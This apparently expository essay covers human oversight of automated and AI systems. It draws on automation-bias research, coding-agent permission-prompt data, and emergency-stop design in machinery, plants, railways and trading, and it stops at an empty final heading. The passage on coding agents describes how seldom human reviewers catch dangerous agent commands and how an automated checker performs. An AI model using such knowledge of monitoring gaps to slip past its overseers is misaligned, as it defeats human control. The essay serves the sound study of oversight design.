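Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from different governments. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. He concluded from earlier research that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. If he is even partly right about this, it follows, as he also argues, that a government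 can adopt a flawed or unfair tool, point to the official who has the last word, and avoid the question of whether it should use the tool at all.

In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, who was sentenced to prison by a judge who had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis could not examine how the program weighed its inputs because the company treated that as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores, with written warnings about their limits, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It accepted a program that the defendant couldn't inspect partly because the judge kept discretion over the sentence.

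Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify why the decision should involve one and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The justification would then have to be open to public review and approved through a democratic process. This would catch some bad tools that a human reviewer can't fix, but it would also delay useful ones, and agencies could come to write the justifications as a routine formality.

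The objection is weaker against the AI Act than against a law that relies only on a human reviewer. Providers of high-risk systems must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and under Article 14, oversight is meant to deal with the risks that remain. Practitioners likewise said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that oversight isn't meant to be a "catchall". Whether it becomes one will depend on how strictly regulators enforce the other requirements.

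In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers must decide what the human is for before they require one. They use the term "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", for the mistake of assuming that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. A combined system can also have weaknesses that neither part has alone, such as a bad handover between the person and the machine.

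Crootof and her colleagues identify nine roles a human might have. A person might correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. A person might also slow a process down, help users deal with the system, stand in for human values, or be there only to preserve a job.

These roles need different people and different working conditions. Someone who corrects a medical program's errors needs clinical knowledge and access to the patient's records. Someone whose role is to slow down a process needs no expertise, but would be a hindrance in an emergency. If a law requires only "a human in the loop", employers can't know whom to hire and inspectors can't tell whether that person is doing the job. The three scholars would rather regulate the person and machine as one system, and they look to railways, nuclear power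 and medical devices for lessons.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Dignity is one reason to require a human even if that person never makes a decision more accurate. Many people feel that a decision to take away their benefits or send them to prison should come from someone who can understand what it means to them. A human who listens and explains may meet this need even if the outcome stays the same. A clerk who reads out the computer's verdict and isn't allowed to discuss it does very little to meet it, so dignity is a much stronger reason to require a hearing than to require a human signature.

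Human oversight can also provide accountability. If a named official must approve a decision, a court or a journalist has somebody to question. But the official may get the blame for failures that others designed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator had been watching her phone, so the blame wasn't misplaced, but investigators had also found serious faults in how Uber ran its tests.

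Contestability is probably the strongest of these reasons, because the human reviews the decision afterward with new information. An applicant might show that an unpaid debt belongs to somebody with the same name. The reviewer then only has to check a fact that the software had wrong, and doesn't have to predict repayment better than the software does.

Appeals also make better use of reviewers' time. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 200 of them appeal, and each review takes an hour. If the lender spent those 200 hours checking all the refusals in advance, each refusal would get 72 seconds.

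This works only for people who know that they can object and what to object to. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how her data had actually been used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Her right to that explanation depended on the decision being automated. Article 86 of the AI Act will go somewhat further by giving people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in certain decisions, including those that a human made.

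## How well people perform when placed in or on the loop

A rule that puts a person in or on the loop assumes that the person can tell when the machine is wrong and then do better. Psychologists and engineers were testing this assumption decades before lawmakers relied on it for AI. Their results depend heavily on how often the machine is wrong and what else the person can see.

### The ironies of automation

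In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how the work of operators in chemical plants and similar processes changes when a computer takes over most of it. Designers often see operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult.

Operators lose manual control skills when they don't use them. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore handle the plant like a beginner when the controller fails, which is also when the plant is most likely to need unusual actions. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel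 for what the process was doing, but operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time.

Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, a person can't check its decisions as they happen. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. Managers traditionally tried to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. At one plant, managers had to be there at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

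Her paper argued from industrial experience and earlier studies. A more recent measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The evidence is suggestive, because something else, such as a heavier workload, may have changed at the same time.

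Bainbridge's proposed remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

In 2010, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and other researchers reported that more automation did not necessarily worsen people's response to failures. In a section of Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, Wickens set out the conventional view that more automation improves routine work but worsens the response to failures, partly because people remember less about actions they didn't come up with themselves. He suggested that clear displays and training to "expect the unexpected" might protect people's performance.

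### Watching for rare errors

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed faint signals late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one each second. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each half hour after that.

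Bainbridge cited this research when she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a little too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end. But missing a quarter of the warnings would be unacceptable in many monitoring jobs.

People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. An overseer may therefore catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves. The improvement is still worth having because the total number of missed errors can fall. At those rates, a person checking 1,000 pictures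 would miss 35 of the 500 tools in the first case and 3 of the 10 in the second.

In automation bias experiments, people rely on the machine even when they can see evidence that it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

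This kind of inattention is partly a response to having other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between good and poor. Those whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, at least in a short session. Looking elsewhere may be reasonable for an overseer with other work, because checking a system that has been right for an hour usually turns up nothing.

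### Comparing the pair with its better member

To find out whether a person and an AI work well together, researchers need to test the person alone, the AI alone and both together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that had done all three. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

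People working with AI outperformed people working alone by an effect size of 0.64, which is medium to large. But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The first result matters to a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge and wants to know whether AI will help. A government adding a human reviewer to an AI system needs to know whether the reviewer improves on the AI, which depends largely on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

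Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

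Simple arithmetic shows why a better AI makes the reviewer's job harder. On a question with two possible answers, every override either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one:

change in correct answers = (AI errors × share caught) − (correct AI answers × share wrongly overruled)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 80 times in 100, the reviewer fixes 12 answers and spoils 4, for a gain of 8. If the AI is right 95 times in 100, the same reviewer fixes 3 and spoils about 5, so the review makes the results slightly worse.

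This calculation of average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it doesn't settle whether to have a human reviewer when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as is often the case in oversight. If the three corrected errors would have left children in danger, and the five wrong overrides led only to unnecessary home visits, most people would keep the reviewer.

Most of the experiments involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and on these the combination of person and AI did worse by 0.27. On tasks such as writing or making images, it did better by 0.19, although that figure could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, which is the usual arrangement under an approval rule. Only three experiments gave the person and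 the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion. AI has become much more capable since 2023, so it probably now outperforms people at more of these tasks.

### Hiring and child protection

Discrimination in hiring is a hard test of human oversight because a single decision may look sensible. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, and 528 provided usable data. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two from one group and one from the other.

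Without AI advice, or with even-handed advice, participants favoured each group about equally often. When a simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other, they favoured the recommended group up to 90% of the time. With milder bias, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' choices and the AI's. Even people who called the advice poor were swayed under some conditions. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the EU AI Act's duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. The findings are a problem for that approach because people can distrust advice and still follow it.

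However, the experiment made it easy to follow the AI. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants who accepted the AI's two suggestions still chose suitable people. The bias would show up only across many decisions, and each participant made just four.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found them as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reported that decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, though still some.

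A study of real recruiters was more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by the Danish job portal Jobindex, where Kaya works. Recruiters could look at 100 candidates suggested by an AI before searching the database themselves, or skip the list. They couldn't see candidates' names, photographs or gender. The researchers compared the share of available women whom recruiters contacted with the share of available men, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment.

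Recruiters who skipped the list had a ratio of 0.81. If Jobindex had simply contacted the AI's top suggestions, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who looked at the list and then searched for themselves had a ratio of 0.85. Their ratio was 0.79 for candidates from the list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards.

The recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, so differences between the vacancies might explain the gap between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratio also doesn't measure which candidates were best for the job. But recruiters at Jobindex could act on doubts about the AI's list because searching the whole database was part of their work, whereas Wilson's participants could choose only among the five people on the screen.

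The same advantage may have helped call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault gave some of them wrong scores without their knowledge. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers also had the caller's account and county records to go on.

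### Combining separate diagnoses

Combining separate judgements from people and AI has worked well in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses that medical professionals and AI models made for more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of people and AI were more accurate than people or AI alone, and groups with several of each did best. People and AI tended to make different errors, so one was often right when the other was wrong.

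Each member of these groups makes a diagnosis without seeing the others', and a calculation combines them, so nobody approves or rejects the AI's answer. This protects the human judgement from automation bias, because the doctor has committed to an answer before any advice could influence it. But it takes longer than a quick approval, since the doctor must work through every case. The study used written cases, so it doesn't show whether patients would do better. A hospital would also have to decide what to do when the combined answer contradicts the doctor who is legally responsible.

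### Approving an AI agent's commands

Coding agents now provide data on approval steps at a much larger scale, because the software can record every answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 99% of the proposed commands are safe, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve about 99% of them.

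But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes the goal in ordinary language, and users see far fewer plans than commands. Some rejections were probably matters of taste, such as preferring a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They refused the command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI checker called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

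The testers performed poorly even when fresh, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Some may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed nothing bad could happen in a test environment. Adding them to the automated checker would also have achieved little, because they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. The two together would have stopped just under 90%.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the checker or the testers would have stopped a safe one, and a checker can score well on such a test by blocking too much. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the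 two groups may have been doing different work.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used auto mode unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. This moves the user from being in the loop for each command to being on the loop for the whole session. If auto mode's checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

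Many experienced users had already made this move. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by around 750 sessions. Over the same course, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent went up from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the next stop.)

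Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but a user who approves each command has less need to interrupt, because refusing the next one has the same effect. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that users were following the work, but not that they would notice a rare, dangerous command. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

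An agent can reduce the need for constant watching by asking questions when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions direct the user's attention to a particular doubt, but they give no protection when the agent is confidently wrong.

Interface designers distinguish interrupting an agent from taking over. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. Interruption pauses or stops the agent's work, while takeover lets the user do the next step directly, for example by typing into the web page the agent was using. Neither settles what happens to an action already under way. If an agent has moved half of a customer database to a new server when the user interrupts,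 the safest response might be to stop, finish the transfer or undo it.

Some agents also have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise while the agent is on a sensitive site, such as a bank's. Feng and colleagues point out that watching doesn't guarantee attention or control. They compared designs without testing users, so it remains unclear how quickly people using any of these interfaces notice a problem or how well they recover from it.

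### Moral crumple zones

Even when human oversight is weak, the person closest to a failure can still be blamed for it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because the blame they absorb protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents that predate current AI, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

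At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They made serious mistakes, but they needed to know the valve's position, and the light showed only the command.

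On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft fell into the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They had to take over a difficult task from the automation with hardly any practice, which is close to what Bainbridge had described.

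Elish's term applies when a person gets more blame than their control over the outcome justifies. The operator can still be partly at fault, as in Tempe, where she was watching her phone. Before an accident, a company could check whether blaming the operator would be fair by asking whether a competent person, with the same screen and the same few seconds, would usually prevent the harm. If only about one tester in seven refuses a dangerous command, an employer who disciplines a programmer for approving one is punishing something most programmers would have done.

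A record of approvals can make the unfairness worse, because it shows that a named person clicked "approve" at 3:42 p.m. but probably not that this was the 60th request of the afternoon. Investigators would also need to look at the rate of requests and the information on the screen to determine how much control the person had.

### When a human check works

Independent information seems to matter most. The Allegheny call workers and the Danish recruiters had other sources of information, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado relied on a display that was wrong. But people can ignore independent information, as Skitka's students did when they followed the aid against their own gauges. People are more likely to use what they know if they are asked for a judgement before they see the machine's answer, as in the diagnosis study.

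Whether to rely on a person should depend on how much time is available. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown could work if a process could safely run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process.

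Feedback lets people learn when to trust a system, but many jobs provide very little. A loan officer who follows an AI's advice to refuse an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Experience may not be enough, though. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. Organisations can improve feedback by telling reviewers which of their past overrides were right, and by approving a random sample of cases they would otherwise reject, where a mistake would do little harm.

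Authority means being able to refuse a system's recommendation without having to defend every refusal. Some obstacles to refusing are tolerable, since the call workers in Allegheny overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's permission. But a reviewer whose manager complains about each delay has less reason to look for errors, whatever formal powers the job includes.

Errors also have to be frequent enough to keep the reviewer's attention. Where real errors are rare, an organisation can plant some. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage and then telling the screener that the weapon was a test. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid much of this loss of trust if reviewers know about the practice and are told immediately after each one that it was planted.

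The laboratory evidence for these conditions has limits. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI at work. Volunteers usually take part for an hour or less, with an unfamiliar system and little to lose, so they could be more careless than someone protecting their own company's data. But experiments tend to contain far more errors than ordinary work, because researchers can't wait months for one. Frequent errors make people more alert. Anthropic's testers each faced a dangerous command within a single session, while a programmer at work might not see one all year. Their 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high an estimate for real work.

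## Emergency stops in machinery, process plants and trading

A person who can't correct a machine's mistake may still be able to stop the machine. Stopping takes less skill than taking over, because the operator doesn't have to know what the machine should have done instead. Factory engineers have standardized the emergency stop, usually as a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background.

The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts or reduces a hazard. It must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions without impairing protective ones such as fire suppression. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the emergency stop device, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

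The standard also requires that the person pressing the button not have to consider the effects. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller shouldn't have to wonder whether stopping the roller will make things worse, because the designer must have settled that beforehand.

### Three ways to stop a machine

A companion standard for electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories:

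- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
- Category 1 uses the power to bring the parts to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the parts to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Suppose a saw blade turns 3,000 times a minute. If it slows evenly to a halt over 60 seconds after the power goes off, it makes another 1,500 turns. If the motor can brake it in 6 seconds, it makes only 150. A category 1 stop would be safer here if the electronics controlling the motor still work. If they might be the cause of the emergency, the designer may prefer category 0 with a mechanical brake.

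Category 2 suits a pause in production, such as a robot arm holding its position while a worker loads a part. *Stop Category*, a guide by the sensor maker wenglor, says category 2 is not for emergencies. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of ISO 13850, likewise allowed only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops and required a risk assessment to choose between them.

Stopping movement is also different from cutting off energy. *E-Stop*, by the equipment maker Leuze, calls the first "E-Stop" and the second "E-Off". A machine's wiring can still be live when its motor is safely at rest, so stopping the motor would do little to help someone receiving an electric shock.

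### Safe states and dead-man's controls

A halted system is in a safe state when it does no further harm, which can require some parts to stay on. The European Commission's guide to machinery law explains that some parts need power after a stop to keep them from falling, and that cooling or dust extraction may have to continue. A magnetic chuck, which grips a piece of metal while a machine grinds it, has to stay on until the metal stops moving, or the metal could fly out.

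Where they can, designers make machines return to a safe state when they lose power. For instance, electricity can hold a brake off a wheel against the force of a spring, so that the spring closes the brake if the electricity fails. The European Union's machinery regulation applies the same principle to communications, so losing a network connection must not make a machine dangerous or prevent it from completing a stop.

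Dead-man's controls extend this idea to the operator, who must keep holding a lever or pressing a pedal for the machine to run. The EU regulation requires this "sustained action" for self-propelled machines whose driver walks with them. Unlike an emergency button, the control doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so it still works if the operator faints.

A dead man's pedal, which brakes a train when the driver releases it, can fail if something else keeps it pressed. In 2003 a train derailed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, after its driver had a heart attack. The inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably held the pedal down. Seven people died, including the driver. Many railways now also use vigilance devices, which brake the train unless the driver responds to a periodic signal. Some handheld robot controls have a three-position switch that lets the robot move only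 in the middle position, because a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it.

### Why the button is a backup

Both editions of ISO 13850 forbid using an emergency stop as a substitute for other protection. A guard keeps a hand away from a blade even when nobody is paying attention, whereas an emergency stop works only after somebody has seen the danger and reached the button. There may not be time for that. A hand moving at 2 metres a second covers the last 20 centimetres to a blade in a tenth of a second, faster than anyone could react.

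People also use emergency stops in ways their designers didn't intend. Operators of the lifting platforms that raise workers to roofs and ceilings have for years pressed the emergency stop to disable the controls while they work, so that nobody moves the platform by accident. An investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the way operators isolate the controls can introduce a hazard at height, according to *Safe methods of isolation of platform controls on Mobile Elevating Work Platforms*, from the industry's trade body, IPAF.

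The regulator, HSE, had told manufacturers that pressing the emergency stop must not disable safety systems such as overload and tilt monitoring. According to International Rental News' *HSE retracts emergency stop statement* (2025), HSE withdrew that statement after industry associations objected that it didn't reflect how people commonly use the buttons. A regulator and an industry could therefore disagree about what should keep running after an emergency stop, even on a familiar machine.

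### The escalator

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses an escalator, a process plant, a railway and agentic AI to illustrate four kinds of stopping problem. The escalator is the simplest because anyone can see the hazard, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is generally safe.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

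The button would have worked for any of those riders. Perhaps they didn't notice it, didn't realise how serious the situation was, or thought pressing it was a job for staff. According to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the transit authority later stressed that anyone can press the red button in an emergency. *Escalator Safety* (2026), from the neighbouring City of Cambridge, advises riders to look for the buttons before they step on.

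In July the same escalator trapped another rider's clothing. This time the person ahead pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and the rider escaped with a hand injury. The authority had run a publicity campaign between the two incidents, which may have helped, but one rescue is weak evidence for that, especially as the rescuer was already close to the rider who fell.

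A conspicuous stop button on an escalator can invite misuse, and an abrupt stop can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider by catching their clothing. London instead relies partly on fines for people who activate an emergency system without reasonable cause.

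### The process plant

In a chemical plant, an emergency stop can cause an accident. Suppose a reaction gives off heat and a pump circulates water to carry the heat away. If an operator cuts all the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues. Say the mixture initially warms by 1 °C a minute, and the rate doubles with every 10 °C. If plenty of material remains to react, the first 10 °C take about 7 minutes, the next 10 less than 4, and the next 10 less than 2. The operator would have been safer leaving the pump on and shutting off the supply of chemicals first.

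Engineers plan the shutdown of a process plant as a sequence. Operators respond to early alarms. If a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit, an automatic safety system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. If that system fails, relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. The automatic system gives the kind of rapid response that Bainbridge wanted for failures too fast for a person to handle.

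US rules also restrict who may carry out the shutdown, assigning it to "qualified operators", but the worker who first smells gas may not be one. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge order one. Workers who notice a problem can therefore act on it without having to know the right shutdown sequence.

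A good shutdown system still depends on the right signal to trigger it. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms showed high pressure, but staff attributed it to a common problem with condensed water. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

Attackers can also target the safety system. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, reportedly in Saudi Arabia. They found it because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.

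### The railway

A train that stops can endanger the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and put small explosive charges on the rails along the way. The next train's wheels would set them off, and its driver had to stop. At 3 miles an hour, the walk took 15 minutes. As trains became faster, the guard had to walk further, and railways turned to radios, telephones and electrical clips that set the signals to danger.

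A passenger's alarm does not always stop the train. On current British carriages, it applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out more easily than in a tunnel.

This is sensible, but passengers need to know that someone has heard them. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13 people, including children, climbed out onto the track. In 2023, about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers evacuated themselves from a train at Clapham Common. Investigators thought that failing to apply the lessons of Holland Park might have contributed.

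False alarms also disrupt rail networks. The British train company Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, about 19 minutes each.

A train can also be stationary without being in a safe state. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes that would lose pressure unless the locomotive was running. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled more than seven miles into the town, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian and US regulators responded with new rules for securing unattended trains.

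### Knight Capital and "kill functionality"

Stopping a trading system is closer to stopping an AI agent than stopping machinery or a process plant is, because a trading system is software and can do great damage in minutes. The standard example is Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US markets regulator's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes what happened.

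In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the part of Power Peg that stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

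When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and began trading without limit. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades involving more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million on the positions it accumulated, or about $10 million per minute of trading. If the losses had grown steadily, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $400 million.

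Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. An internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

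Staff tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running Power Peg too. A reliable way to disconnect the router would have let them investigate without making matters worse. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group.

A US rule already required brokers to have controls that blocked erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under that rule. Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", meaning they can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets they use. They must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

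Cancelling orders wouldn't have been enough at Knight, because the router would have kept sending new ones. Cancellation also couldn't have reversed completed trades. When Knight stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion, and those positions could keep losing money. In trading, stopping new orders limits the harm, but the firm may still be far from safe.

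### How "kill switch" spread

On vehicles, "kill switch" usually means a switch that cuts the engine, either to protect people or to prevent theft. A motorcyclist can reach one without letting go of the handlebar. Many small motorboats have one attached to a cord clipped to the driver, which stops the engine if the driver falls overboard. Car owners have also installed hidden kill switches to prevent thieves from starting the engine.

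The smartphone kill switch was meant to deter theft. In 2014, California passed a law requiring new smartphones to let their owners disable them remotely if they were stolen. A disabled phone is worth less to a thief, and the owner can restore it if it turns up. The phone posed no danger, and the person using the switch could be hundreds of miles away.

In 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would have let the president order emergency measures at critical networks during a cyberattack. Critics called this power an "internet kill switch" and said it would let the president turn off the internet. The sponsors denied this, and they responded to the phrase by adding a clause to their 2011 version stating that no federal official could shut down the internet. Neither bill became law.

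The label also suggested a single switch that the internet doesn't have. Egypt's government cut off most of the country's access in January 2011 by ordering internet providers to disconnect. This was feasible because a few companies carried most of the traffic, and it would have been harder for a government facing hundreds of providers.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from the research centre CSET, treat "kill switch" and "emergency shutdown system" as interchangeable and give refineries and chemical plants as examples. The comparison is useful because engineers in those industries take shutdown seriously. But a refinery's shutdown system is designed for one known process, whereas Feldgoise and colleagues expect different AI incidents to need different kill switches, possibly controlled by different companies.

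### What a dependable stop requires

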